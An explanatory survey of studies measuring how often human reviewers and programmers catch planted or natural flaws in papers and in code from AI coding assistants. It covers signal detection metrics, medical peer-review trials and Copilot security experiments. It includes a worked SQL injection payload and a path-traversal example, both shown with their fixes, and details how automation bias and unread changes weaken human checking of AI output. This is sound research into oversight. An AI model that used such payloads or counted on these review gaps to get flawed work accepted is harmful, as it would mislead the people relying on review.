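# How well people find planted and natural flaws in AI-written code and research papers

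## What counts as detecting a flaw, and how is it measured?

The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude now write computer programs, analyse data and draft whole research papers. Some of this work contains mistakes, and the usual safeguard is for a person to read it before anyone relies on it. Researchers measure how many of the mistakes people find in several ways: they hide errors in a text and count how many readers report, ask experts to go through papers that AI systems wrote, or watch programmers decide whether to keep a model's suggestion. The resulting percentages are hard to compare without knowing what each study counted as finding a flaw.

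### What a checker has to do

Programmers who share a code base propose changes through pull requests, which colleagues can inspect before the changes go in. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers usually read the changed lines and attach comments, the author revises, and the reviewers accept the change, reject it or wait for another round. Code review is meant to catch defects, spread knowledge through the team and share ownership of the code. Google reviews nearly every change and asks the reviewer to confirm that the code does what its author claims and that another engineer can understand it. The company considers comprehensible code a bigger benefit of review than correct code, and it treats review as one of several defences, worth having even if imperfect.

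AI tools seem to be moving reviewers further from line-by-line checking. Newman and colleagues asked developers at one large software company about this, and 71% of the 322 who answered said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. A reviewer thinking about design may well miss a small error such as a wrong comparison sign.

Peer review is roughly the equivalent of code review for research papers. Researchers in the same field read a paper before a journal or conference publishes it, and recommend acceptance or rejection. ICML (2026), a large machine-learning conference, asks reviewers to judge whether a paper is technically sound, which may mean verifying proofs, or checking whether the experiments test the hypotheses and whether the claims follow from the results. Reviewers also rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and anyone who picks 3 ("fairly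 confident") or lower declares that they did not carefully check the mathematics or other details. Two other machine-learning conferences also limit what reviewers must check. NeurIPS (2026) does not expect reviewers of theoretical papers to verify every line, and lets reviewers on its datasets track skip the supplementary material. ICLR does not require reviewers to read the appendix. A reviewer can therefore meet a conference's requirements without examining the part of the paper that contains the flaw.

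Data analyses have no settled procedure of this kind, and often only the person who asked the question checks the answer. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, give an example modelled on cases from practice. A user asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. The system counts the rows whose location column names the state and returns 2, but the true answer is 213. The count is too low because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago, and the state now appears only in the prefix of each site's identifier. The query runs without error and the arithmetic is right. The workflow records (the code, logs and intermediate results behind an answer) would help only a checker who knew that the column was no longer used.

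### Planted and natural flaws

A detection rate is the number of flaws a reader finds divided by the number there were to find. Experimenters can fix the second number in advance by planting errors in code or a text. If they plant ten flaws and a reader reports four of them, the detection rate is 40%. Every other reader of the same document has the same ten to find. Planting also lets experimenters show some people a flawed version and others a clean but otherwise identical one.

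Planted flaws can be less realistic than natural ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) warns that injected bugs may have variable names no programmer would choose, or logic that fits badly with the surrounding program. The paper deals with automated bug-finding tools, but the warning also applies to studies of people.

The experimenter also chooses how hard the planted errors are to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first batch was too easy, so he made later ones harder, partly by deleting sentences whose absence a careful reader should notice. How his errors compare in kind and frequency with those in real papers is unknown. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that detection by AI systems mostly rose as planted errors became more blatant, so any single detection rate depends on the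 mix of subtle and blatant errors.

Natural flaws arise during ordinary work, and someone identifies them afterwards. They are realistic by definition and include mistakes that no experimenter would think of. But nobody knows how many went unnoticed. Suppose a reviewer finds 8 of the 10 known flaws in a program, a rate of 80%. If the program has another 10 that no one has found, the true rate is 8 out of 20, or 40%. The measured rate is usually too high, as in this example, because the flaws missing from the list are the ones that everybody missed.

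A test that does not depend on reviewers can supply a better list of flaws. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) collected short designs for circuits, most of them failed attempts by language models, and used simulation to identify the faulty ones. But 6 of the 120 designs labelled faulty were sound and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of all the apparent misses.

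The same work directly compares planted and natural flaws, though with AI models as the checkers. On 42 designs, twelve models together missed 28 of 504 natural bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug typically changes one visible symbol, whereas a natural bug sits in code that a model generated to look right. The gap may be smaller or larger for people, and an experimenter who deliberately plants subtle flaws could reverse it.

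Experimenters who plant flaws must also decide whether to warn participants to look for a given kind of flaw. The detection rate among warned participants measures what share of flaws people can find when they search for them, which may be well above the share they find in their normal work.

### Noticing, naming, rejecting and repairing

Studies often report one of four outcomes as detection, though each can occur without the others. For example, a program may build a database query by pasting in whatever a user types. This is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, because the typed text can contain commands. A reviewer may notice that something about the line is odd, name the flaw correctly by explaining how the text becomes a command, reject the change, or repair it by rewriting the query so that typed text can never act as a command.

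A reviewer can notice a flaw without reporting it. In tests on papers with one planted error each, the AI reviewer in *ProReviewer* (2026) recorded some errors in its working log but left them out of the final review. Scoring only the review would count those errors as missed. A human reviewer who has a doubt but cannot say exactly what is wrong, and so doesn't mention it, would leave even less evidence of having noticed.

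Rejection is weak evidence that the checker found the flaw. A peer reviewer may turn down a paper as unoriginal and never see that its statistics are wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI overseers, recorded separately whether a rejection named the requirement that the work had violated, and called this a right-reason hit. In Mahmud's tests, one model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled 74% of the faulty designs as faulty but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. Conversely, a reviewer using the ICML scale can list real weaknesses and still recommend a weak accept.

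Repairing a flaw takes more than locating it. In a small user study in *MintHint* (2013), programmers working without the tool's repair hints located the faulty statement in 8 of 10 tasks and fixed the program in 6. With so few tasks, the gap is only suggestive. Success at repair can also overstate understanding, because a language model can often write a new working program from the specification without working out what was wrong with the old one.

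### Detection rate, false alarms and d′

When a checker must accept or reject each piece of work, there are four possible results.

| | Checker rejects | Checker accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Work is flawed** | Detection, or hit | False acceptance, or miss |
| **Work is correct** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The detection rate, or hit rate, is the share of flawed pieces that the checker rejects. The false-acceptance rate is the remainder, so a checker who detects 60% of flawed pieces falsely accepts 40%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct pieces that the checker rejects. In studies where people list individual flaws, the detection rate is the share of known flaws that they list, and a false alarm is a correct passage that they mark as wrong.

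A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate beside it. A checker who flags everything detects 100% of the flaws and has told the author nothing. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics for decisions under uncertainty, combines the two rates into one measure of how well the checker tells flawed work from correct work:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The measure d′ (read "d prime") assumes that each piece of work arouses some degree of suspicion in the checker. Flawed work arouses more on average, but the ranges for flawed and correct work overlap, so the checker sets a threshold and rejects anything above it. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of work, d′ is the distance between their averages, in standard deviations. The function z gives the point on a bell curve below which a given share falls, in standard deviations from the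 average, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

A checker who rejects 60% of flawed programs and 20% of correct ones has a d′ of z(0.60) − z(0.20), which is about 0.25 + 0.84, or 1.1. A second checker who rejects 90% of flawed programs and 57% of correct ones also has a d′ of about 1.1. The second checker's detection rate is 50% higher, but only because they have a lower threshold for rejecting programs, not because they are better at telling flawed programs from correct ones. Chen and colleagues measure that threshold separately as the criterion c, which is minus half the sum of the two z values. A lower c means a stronger leaning towards rejection, and c is about +0.3 for the first checker and −0.7 for the second.

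For the checker who flags everything, both rates are 100% and z is infinite. Researchers deal with this by adding a small correction to the counts, commonly half a case. With equal numbers of flawed and correct pieces, this checker's d′ is then zero, the same as for someone who tosses a coin. Mahmud's tests give a less extreme example. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5 caught similar shares of the faulty designs, 98% and 96%, but GPT-4.1 also rejected 59% of the correct designs, while Haiku rejected only 2%. Their d′ values work out at about 1.9 and 3.9.

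Researchers cannot calculate d′ from a study that shows people only flawed work, because it gives no false-alarm rate. False alarms are also hard to count in papers, since a paper with ten planted errors usually contains natural ones as well. Litvak could not say whether the many comments from his AI reviewers that didn't match a planted error were false alarms or real discoveries. Finally, d′ does not measure what share of a checker's alarms are justified, because that also depends on how rare flaws are.

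Some studies also reverse the labels. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts a hit when a person accepts correct advice from an AI and a false alarm when a person accepts incorrect advice. The second case is a false acceptance in the table above.

### The arithmetic of several reviewers

Conferences and software teams often assign more than one reviewer, hoping that one will see what another misses. If three reviewers each find 30% of the flaws, and their misses are statistically independent, meaning that one reviewer missing a flaw doesn't change the chance that another will, then the chance that all three miss a given flaw is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Together they find about 66% of the flaws, more than twice what one finds alone.

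Real reviewers rarely meet that condition, because some flaws are hard for everyone. Suppose half the flaws are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer finds 55% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. Each reviewer still finds 30% overall, but three reviewers together miss 0.45³, or 9%, of the easy flaws and 0.95³, or 86%, of the hard ones. They therefore miss 47% of all flaws instead of 34%. If all three find exactly the same flaws, they miss 70%, the same as one reviewer.

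Software engineers ran into this problem when they tried to make programs reliable by having separate teams each write a version of the same program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts an experiment, published by Knight and Leveson in 1986, in which the versions failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers with the same training or reference materials tend to misread a problem in the same way. Later work found that using several versions could still improve reliability, but by less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

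Shared materials can undermine the independence of checks more than shared training can. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two checks on satellite data that both imported the same table of constants, so comparing their results could not reveal an error in the table. A second pass over the data revealed the errors through comparison with the source's own definitions. Similarly, three peer reviewers who read the same paper without opening the code will all miss a flaw that is visible only in the code. Of the 100 errors that Litvak planted, every AI system missed the same seven, all of which were pieces of information that he had removed.

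Consulting the same machine can lead all the reviewers to miss the same flaws. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss problems that the machine did not flag. Skitka's *Automation* calls the first a commission error and the second an omission error. Overtrust is relying on a system more than its reliability warrants, although Lee and See's *Trust in automation* uses the word only for the attitude and treats reliance as behaviour that may follow from it.

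## How many planted errors did reviewers find before AI wrote the work?

In three large trials run by medical journals between 1998 and 2008, reviewers missed most of the serious errors in research papers. In later experiments, many conference reviewers and programmers also overlooked serious flaws. People wrote the work in all of these studies, so a low detection rate in AI-written work does not by itself show that AI has made flaws harder to find.

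### Three trials at medical journals

In 1998 Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn reported a trial at the BMJ, a general medical journal, in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*. They took a paper the journal was about to publish, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 returned a report. These reviewers commented on an average of about two of the eight weaknesses, or roughly 25%. Only 10% commented on four or more, and 16% commented on none. If every reviewer had an independent 25% chance of catching each weakness, about 10% would have caught none (0.75⁸). The actual figure of 16% suggests that some reviewers were generally less thorough than others.

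Godlee and colleagues mainly tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who the authors are, or when they must sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference, and the group averages ranged only from 1.7 to 2.1 weaknesses found. One group did not know it was part of a study. The researchers pooled it with a group that knew but otherwise received the same instructions, and the pooled average was 1.9. Knowing about the study told reviewers much less than a warning about planted errors would have.

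William Baxt and colleagues ran a similar test at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* and published it the same year, under the title *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* They invented a manuscript about a trial of the drug propranolol for migraine and planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. The major errors invalidated or badly weakened the study's conclusions. The 203 reviewers who sent in a report found about a third of the major errors, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. A reader can find that error by comparing two parts of the paper, without outside knowledge or access to the data.

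Baxt and colleagues also broke the detection rates down by what each reviewer recommended.

| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17% | 12% |
| Revise | 67 | 30% | 22% |
| Reject | 117 | 39% | 25% |

More than half of the reviewers therefore turned the paper down, though on average they named only four of its ten major errors.

Some reviewers may have noticed more errors than they reported. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a scientist recalled unknowingly reviewing a BMJ paper with eight planted errors, probably the one from the 1998 trial. The scientist told the editors that the paper was unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if they wanted a fuller report. That review is useful to an editor, but it would score at most three out of eight. Counts of reported errors therefore understate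 what reviewers who reject a paper could find. But stopping after finding a fatal flaw can't explain the 17% figure for Baxt's reviewers who recommended acceptance, because anyone who had seen such a flaw would be unlikely to recommend publication.

The largest of the three trials tested whether training helps reviewers find errors. In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008), Sara Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to a face-to-face workshop, a self-taught package or no training, and sent them three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors (29%) in the first paper, before any training. Across all three groups, they found an average of 2.71 in the second paper and 3.0 in the third.

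Training had a small effect that did not last. *Effects of Training on Quality of Peer Review* (2004), an earlier report on the same trial by Schroter and colleagues, compared the groups on the paper they reviewed after the training. Trained reviewers found about three of the nine major errors and untrained reviewers about two. Six months later the difference had gone. Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejecting the paper. In the untrained group 76% did so, compared with 84% and 92% in the two trained groups. All the papers were flawed, so the trial did not test whether trained reviewers would also have rejected more good papers. But trained reviewers did identify more real errors, which suggests that training did more than make them harsher, at least for a while.

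Reviewers caught some errors much more often than others. They most often caught biased randomisation, a faulty way of deciding which patients get which treatment. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper pointed it out, compared with under 40% of those who did not reject. Because this error raised the overall average, the other eight must have had an average detection rate of about a quarter or less. The uneven rates also limit how much extra reviewers can add, since they are likely to find the same easy error again.

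### One paper, three errors and 79 reviews

Nihar Shah, who studies peer review at Carnegie Mellon University, tested whether machine-learning reviewers notice planted errors between 2022 and 2024, with the cooperation of a leading conference's programme chairs. According to his slides in NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025), his team wrote a paper and made three variants of it, each with one major error in a contribution that the paper presented as important. All the errors were in the main text, so reviewers could find them without reading the appendices. The variants went through the conference's review process and received 79 reviews.

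Very few reviewers seem to have questioned the erroneous part, but the exact number is uncertain. Makkuni (2025), in *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity*, a student newspaper's report of a talk by Shah, says that 54 reviewers did not comment on the section with the error, 19 believed it was sound, and one thought it looked "really fishy". These counts add up to 74, but there were 79 reviews. Makkuni also ties the counts to only the most blatant of the three errors. That would leave five reviews for the other two variants together, which is hard to believe if the conference treated the variants alike.

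The counts more likely cover all three variants. In that case, excluding the 54 silent and 19 approving reviews leaves 6 of the 79. Shah's slides have a category for reviewers who questioned the erroneous part, with a note that one reviewer "said both", which presumably means this person both called the part sound and questioned it. Counting that reviewer in both categories would bring the number who questioned it to seven. This is a reconstruction, and it does not reconcile Makkuni's single doubter with the other counts. The detection rate would be about 9% with seven doubters and about 1% with one, both far below the rates in the medical trials.

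Shah calls generalisability an important limitation. All 79 reviews were of versions of one paper, and another paper with other errors might give a very different rate. Some of the reviewers may also have used AI. In another talk at the same NeurIPS event, Nitya Thakkar of Stanford University said that 10.6% of ICLR reviewers used language models to help draft their reviews in 2024. Makkuni attributes the misses to pressure and lack of time. This is plausible, but the study, as Shah describes it, did not test that explanation, because it varied the error and not the time available.

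Shah's team also gave the erroneous papers to GPT-4. It consistently found one error, which Makkuni describes as the most blatant. It sometimes found a second, less obvious error, but according to Makkuni only when the researchers told it to look at the relevant section. It never found the third. Shah (2025), in *May the AI Be with Science*, calls GPT-4's performance comparable to that of the 79 reviewers. GPT-4 may have done better than they did on the blatant error, if nearly all the reviewers whose paper contained it missed it.

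In a separate test, *ReviewerGPT?* (Liu and Shah, 2023), GPT-4 checked 13 short computer-science papers, each written with one deliberate error. It found the error in 7. The 6 papers where it failed did not contain a complete proof, so the model could not find the faulty step by following the argument and needed outside knowledge to tell that the claim was false. It also raised false alarms on two of the papers. Eight other models of the time found none of the errors.

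Liu and Shah describe this result, too, as comparable to that of human reviewers, and cite the medical trials. But GPT-4 found 7 of 13 errors (54%), well above the 25% to 34% in those trials, and it had an easier task. Its papers were much shorter, and Liu and Shah told it to check whether any claim was false. They also collected nine answers per paper and counted a success if any of them identified the error. GPT-4 is now outdated, and the best AI system in Litvak's recent test caught 71 of 100 planted errors.

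### Warning programmers about vulnerabilities

No one told these reviewers to look for a particular kind of mistake. In two online experiments with programmers, Larissa Braz and colleagues studied how such instructions affect code review.

Their earlier study, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), asked 146 participants, 105 of them with at least three years' professional experience, to review a code change that contained an improper input validation vulnerability. This means that a program accepts data from outside without checking that it is safe, and it is among the best-known kinds of vulnerability. Participants who missed the vulnerability then learned that the code had one and looked again. Many then found it, but 60 participants, 41% of the whole group, still did not.

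That 41% is hard to attribute to inattention, because these programmers knew there was something to find and were reading a short piece of code. Most of them probably could not recognise the problem when they saw it. Braz and colleagues found that detection was better when the code made a possible attack visible. For instance, a line that pastes typed text into a database query will remind many programmers of a famous attack, but a missing check on a number, such as a check that would stop a customer from ordering minus three items, brings no particular attack to mind.

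It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the warning, because the participants who received it also got a second look at the code, and some might have found the vulnerability on a second reading anyway. *Less Is More* (Braz et al., 2022), a later experiment, avoided this problem by giving different people different instructions from the start. It asked some of its 150 participants simply to review the code and others to focus on security, with or without a checklist.

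The request alone made participants eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. This is a very large effect whether "eight times" compares probabilities or odds. If it compares probabilities, at most 12.5% of the participants who didn't get the request detected one, since eight times any higher rate would exceed 100%. But the usual statistical models for yes-or-no outcomes compare odds, and an eightfold rise in odds is less dramatic. It could, for example, take the detection rate from 25% to 73%.

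The checklists added no significant improvement, even when Braz and colleagues tailored them to the code change and its vulnerabilities. Many participants evidently knew enough to find the flaw but did not use that knowledge until someone mentioned security. Braz and Alberto Bacchelli found a similar pattern in the interviews and survey for *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, also from 2022. When asked what they look for in code review, most developers did not mention security until the researchers asked about it, and then said that they always consider it.

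Peer reviewers may have a similar difficulty, because they must judge originality, importance and clarity as well as correctness. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people may assess each criterion less well when they assess several at once. It also notes that GPT-4 similarly found more flaws when asked for errors than when asked for a general review. This might help explain why a single sentence about security helped programmers a lot, while a whole training course did little for medical reviewers. The sentence told programmers what to look for, while the course had to prepare reviewers for any error a paper might contain. However, the two results come from different professions and tasks, and nobody has compared the two measures in one experiment.

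### How far the baselines can be compared

| Study | Checkers | Planted flaws | Warned? | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues, 1998 | 221 medical reviewers | 8 weaknesses in one paper | No | About 25% |
| Baxt and colleagues, 1998 | 203 medical reviewers | 10 major errors in one paper | No | About 34% |
| Schroter and colleagues, 2008 | 607 medical reviewers enrolled | 9 major errors in each of three papers | No | 29% before training |
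| Shah, 2022–24 | 79 machine-learning reviews | 1 major error in each of three variants | No | Roughly 1% to 9%, uncertain |
| Braz and colleagues, 2021 | 146 programmers | 1 vulnerability in a code change | Only after missing it | 59% after the warning |

Reviewers who weren't warned that papers contained planted errors found about a third of them at best, in studies spanning two fields and more than twenty years. Most of the errors were serious enough to threaten the paper's conclusions, but a serious error can still be hard to notice. A single wrong step in a proof, for example, may look just like a right one.

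Several things could explain the large gap between Shah's result and those of the medical trials. Medical reviewers were reading reports of clinical studies, and they learn to look for the standard weaknesses of such studies, such as a faulty method of randomisation. An error in a new theoretical or algorithmic claim may not take such a familiar form, and conferences do not require reviewers to check every detail. Each medical paper also contained more errors, so a reviewer who became suspicious after finding one had good reason to look for others, whereas Shah's reviewers had only one error to find in an otherwise sound paper.

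When a paper contains several errors, a blatant one could also draw attention away from a subtle one. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* has data on this for AI systems, but not for people. The AI systems detected an error 4.9 percentage points less often when the worst of the other errors in the same copy was blatant than when it was clear. The uncertainty ranged from 11.8 points less often to 1.2 points more often, so there may be no effect.

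Unlike the other experiments, the one by Braz and colleagues warned reviewers about security, so its 59% is best read as an upper limit. A manager can ask reviewers to think about security, but that would do little to help them find an error in the program's arithmetic, and might even distract them from it.

Planted errors also bypass a check that normally comes before review. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, observe that every publication system relies on authors to check their own work before reviewers do. Godlee and colleagues added the eight weaknesses to the BMJ's test paper after it was written, so its authors had no chance to catch them. When a reviewer finds a quarter of the remaining errors in an ordinary paper, those are in addition to any errors its authors have already caught. Gusev and Bernal Neira used AI agents for research in optimisation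 theory and physical science. The agents produced drafts faster than the two researchers could read them, and the researchers estimate that a full review would take months. If someone submitted such drafts unread, the reviewers would be the first people to check them.

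## Do programmers notice security flaws in code an AI assistant gives them?

A programmer who accepts code from an AI coding assistant is the first person to review it and may be the only one. In most experiments on this kind of review, people write security-sensitive programs with an assistant's help, and researchers then inspect the finished programs. They find many flaws, but a flaw does not always mean that the programmer overlooked a bad suggestion, because people also write plenty of insecure code on their own. The most direct evidence of what programmers overlook comes from a small experiment with planted flaws, in which ten professionals using an assistant that wrote code on request accepted 33 of a possible 40 flaws.

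### How working code can be insecure

Suppose a university's website lets visitors look up students by subject. A Python program could build the database query like this:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM students WHERE major = '" + major + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

The plus signs join, or concatenate, the text of the query and whatever the visitor typed. If the visitor types `physics`, the database returns the physics students. If the visitor types `x' OR '1'='1`, the database receives this:

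```sql
SELECT * FROM students WHERE major = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

The quotation mark after the x ends the subject early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, every row meets the condition and the visitor gets the records of all the students. This is SQL injection, named after SQL, the language of database queries. The safe version keeps the command and the typed text apart:

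```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM students WHERE major = %s", (major,))
```

Here `%s` marks the place for a value. The database treats whatever the visitor types only as a value, so it looks for a subject called "x' OR '1'='1" and finds none. Programmers call this a parameterised query.

Both versions return the same students for physics or history, so a programmer who tests the code only with subjects like these sees no difference. The apostrophe in "Women's Studies" would make the first version fail, but few people would think to try that search.

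Language models often write code with security flaws. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) describes an early test of GitHub Copilot, a widely used assistant, in which about 40% of 1,689 programs written for security-sensitive situations were vulnerable. In BaxBench, a later test of the server side of web applications, attackers could exploit roughly half of the programs that worked correctly. Both figures are for code that nobody had edited.

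### Two experiments with models from 2022

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people five short programming tasks. Of these people, 33 could use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex, a language model for code, and the other 14 worked without one. Most participants were university students, and 15% were professionals. Everyone could search the web, had up to two hours and knew the problems related to security. The researchers judged each answer by hand. The table gives the share of each group whose answer contained no security mistakes.

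| Task | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message digitally (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a student to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The assisted group did worse on the first four tasks. On the folder task, the assistant's code often checked only that a file's path began with `/safedir`, the name of the permitted folder. The path `/safedir/../secrets` passes that check, but the two dots mean "go up one level", so the program opens a file outside the folder. On the signing task, one participant received insecure code, wrote tests of whether it worked, and submitted it after it passed.

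The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The group without an assistant was so small that each person counts for 7 percentage points. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and controlled for programming experience and security classes, the assistant cut the odds of a secure answer by nearly half, but this just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). They also report that 36% of assisted participants wrote database code open to SQL injection, against 7% of the others, a significant difference. However, in their full breakdown of the answers to that task, 21% of the unassisted group are classed as insecure, and a gap between 36% and 21% could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

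On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it. Among those with the assistant, the people who trusted it most tended to have insecure answers. On the folder task, people with insecure answers rated its ability to write secure code 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 among the roughly four people with secure answers. This looks like overtrust, but it is unclear whether trust made people careless or whether people who already knew about security both distrusted the assistant and wrote better code.

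Perry and colleagues compared each participant's answers with the most similar code the assistant had produced, and found that 87% of the secure answers had needed significant edits. Requests that led to secure answers often contained some code, such as a function's name and inputs or a small helper function. They were less likely to consist of the assistant's previous output, which can carry a flaw from one attempt to the next.

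Participants could also change a setting that makes the model's output more varied. On the encryption task, 20% of those who changed it gave insecure answers, compared with 70% of those who didn't. The setting may have helped, or people who experiment with settings may be better programmers. Participants with security experience copied less of the assistant's output on most tasks. On the database task, they copied 7% of it, compared with 25% for the other participants. Only 1% of all requests to the assistant mentioned security or safety.

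A second experiment seems to contradict the first. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) asked 58 students to write a shopping-list program in C, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves and can easily corrupt it. Half of the students had an assistant, also built on a Codex model, that suggested the next few lines as they typed. Three of the researchers spent 66 person-hours reading the programs together and marking the security bugs, without knowing who had written which program.

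The 10% in this result is a margin that the researchers chose in advance, though it is sometimes reported as a measured increase ("10% more bugs with assistance"). They used a non-inferiority test, a method from medicine for checking whether a new treatment's side effects exceed the old one's by more than a tolerable margin. If unassisted students wrote 50 bugs per thousand lines, the margin would allow assisted students up to 55. The assisted group stayed within the margin, which is compatible with slightly more bugs, the same number or fewer.

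Counting bugs per line also favours the group that writes more. Assisted students wrote 281 lines on average and the others 248, so at the same rate per line, an assisted program would contain about 13% more bugs. The researchers also compared bugs per function, which largely avoids this problem because everyone had to write the same functions.

Sandoval and colleagues found that students in the assisted group had written 63% of their bugs themselves, while 36% were in suggestions they had accepted. One second-year student accepted a function that copies an item's name into a fixed-size space in memory without checking the name's length. The function passes the basic tests, but a long enough name would overwrite whatever is stored next to that space. The assignment gave the maximum length at the top of the file, so the student had the information needed to spot the flaw.

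The 36% is not a false-acceptance rate because it excludes the flawed suggestions that students rejected. Accepting 36 flawed suggestions would mean rejecting 64% if the assistant made 100 of them, but only 10% if it made 40.

The two experiments conflict less than their headline findings suggest. Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm from the assistant on their one C task. Their assisted group did worse on Python and JavaScript tasks that involved encryption, files and databases. In *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, an account of the shopping-list study, Sandoval (2026) accepts that the result could be reversed for web applications, where injection and login flaws dominate. He adds that people write so many bugs in C, with or without help, that the bugs could hide a difference between the groups. He also warns that "no worse than the control group" does not mean safe.

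Participants in the two studies also worked under different conditions. Perry's participants had two hours to solve several unrelated problems and could copy a complete answer from a separate window. Sandoval's participants had two weeks to write one program, and their assistant suggested short continuations of what they were already writing, so they had more time to notice a mistake and less code to accept at once.

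The studies also used different statistical tests. Perry and colleagues tested for any difference in the share of people with secure answers, while Sandoval and colleagues tested whether an increase in bugs stayed under a limit. Two such experiments could lead to conclusions that sound opposite even if the assistant had the same small effect in both.

Both studies are now dated because they used models from 2022, which wrote a few lines or a function at a time. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) cites a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used AI coding agents every day at work. It also reports that developers increasingly hand over whole tasks and review a shrinking share of the resulting changes. Programmers can't notice flaws in changes they don't read, however good they are at spotting them.

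### Professionals who knew that security counted

Results with newer assistants are not clearly different from those with older ones. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers, most of them freelancers, to write a small web application using the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. They told everyone to pay attention to security and scored each program on five common types of vulnerability. The three groups' scores did not differ significantly, though an experiment of this size could miss a small effect. Jost and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Asare and colleagues, in which 25 students and professionals wrote more secure C code with Copilot on a harder problem and did no better or worse with it on an easier one.

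Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, had 44 professional developers do two tasks, one with Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and one without AI. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to let a program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail account, with the user's consent. Both rely on security APIs, ready-made components for jobs such as encryption and login, which protect the user only if the programmer sets them up correctly. Participants knew the researchers would judge their answers for security as well as function. Each comparison is between 22 developers who had Copilot for a task and 22 who did not.

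On the harder Gmail task, 20 of 22 people got the program working with Copilot and 10 of 22 without it, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23 with Copilot. But nobody produced a fully secure program for either task, with or without Copilot. On the connection task, all 44 people left out a check that the name on the server's certificate, a kind of digital identity card, matched the name of the intended server. Without that check, an attacker with a genuine certificate in another name can pose as the server.

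One omission is enough to fail the "fully secure" standard, and when everyone fails, the overall score can't show whether Copilot made a difference. The counts of particular mistakes also hardly differed with and without Copilot. On the connection task, 18 of 22 people with Copilot chose an outdated version of the encryption protocol or didn't specify one, compared with 19 of 22 without it.

After each task, participants rated their agreement with a statement that they had solved it securely. They acknowledged that the code was insecure in only 11 of the 88 ratings (12.5%), which is the closest these experiments come to a detection rate for natural flaws. Three of the 11 came from the 44 tasks done with Copilot and eight from the 44 done without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

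This measure is imperfect because a participant could disagree with the statement without knowing what was wrong, and someone with real doubts could choose the neutral option. Some of the Gmail programs never ran, and the researchers did not check those for security. All the programs they checked had at least one flaw, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with the 12.5%.

Although all the participants knew that security counted, only two deliberately raised it with Copilot. One asked for a security review of a working Gmail program, received several recommendations and stopped without following them. The other asked Copilot to double-check its code for the encrypted connection, and Copilot removed a setting that accepted any certificate.

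Mousavi and colleagues later added a request for a security review to the end of 38 saved conversations, to see what participants who hadn't asked for one might have gained. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated or unspecified encryption and 42% of the missing name checks, but it did not mention several of the flaws in the Gmail programs. This tested Copilot rather than people, but it suggests that many participants could have had help with some of their mistakes and didn't ask for it.

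Programmers may also use an assistant to repair code they already know is flawed. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) plan an experiment with 60 freelance developers on "fake fixes", repairs that pass the tests the programmer can see but leave the vulnerability in place. Hidden tests run after the repair is submitted will detect them. The researchers expect more fake fixes from people who use an assistant.

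The main experiment has no results yet. The only figures come from a pilot with eight PhD students, who passed all the security tests in 8 of 16 attempts with an assistant and 7 of 16 without. They produced no fake fixes with the assistant and two without it. The researchers expect the opposite, but the pilot is far too small to settle the question. The students said they understood little about the vulnerabilities and so trusted the assistant's output with little checking.

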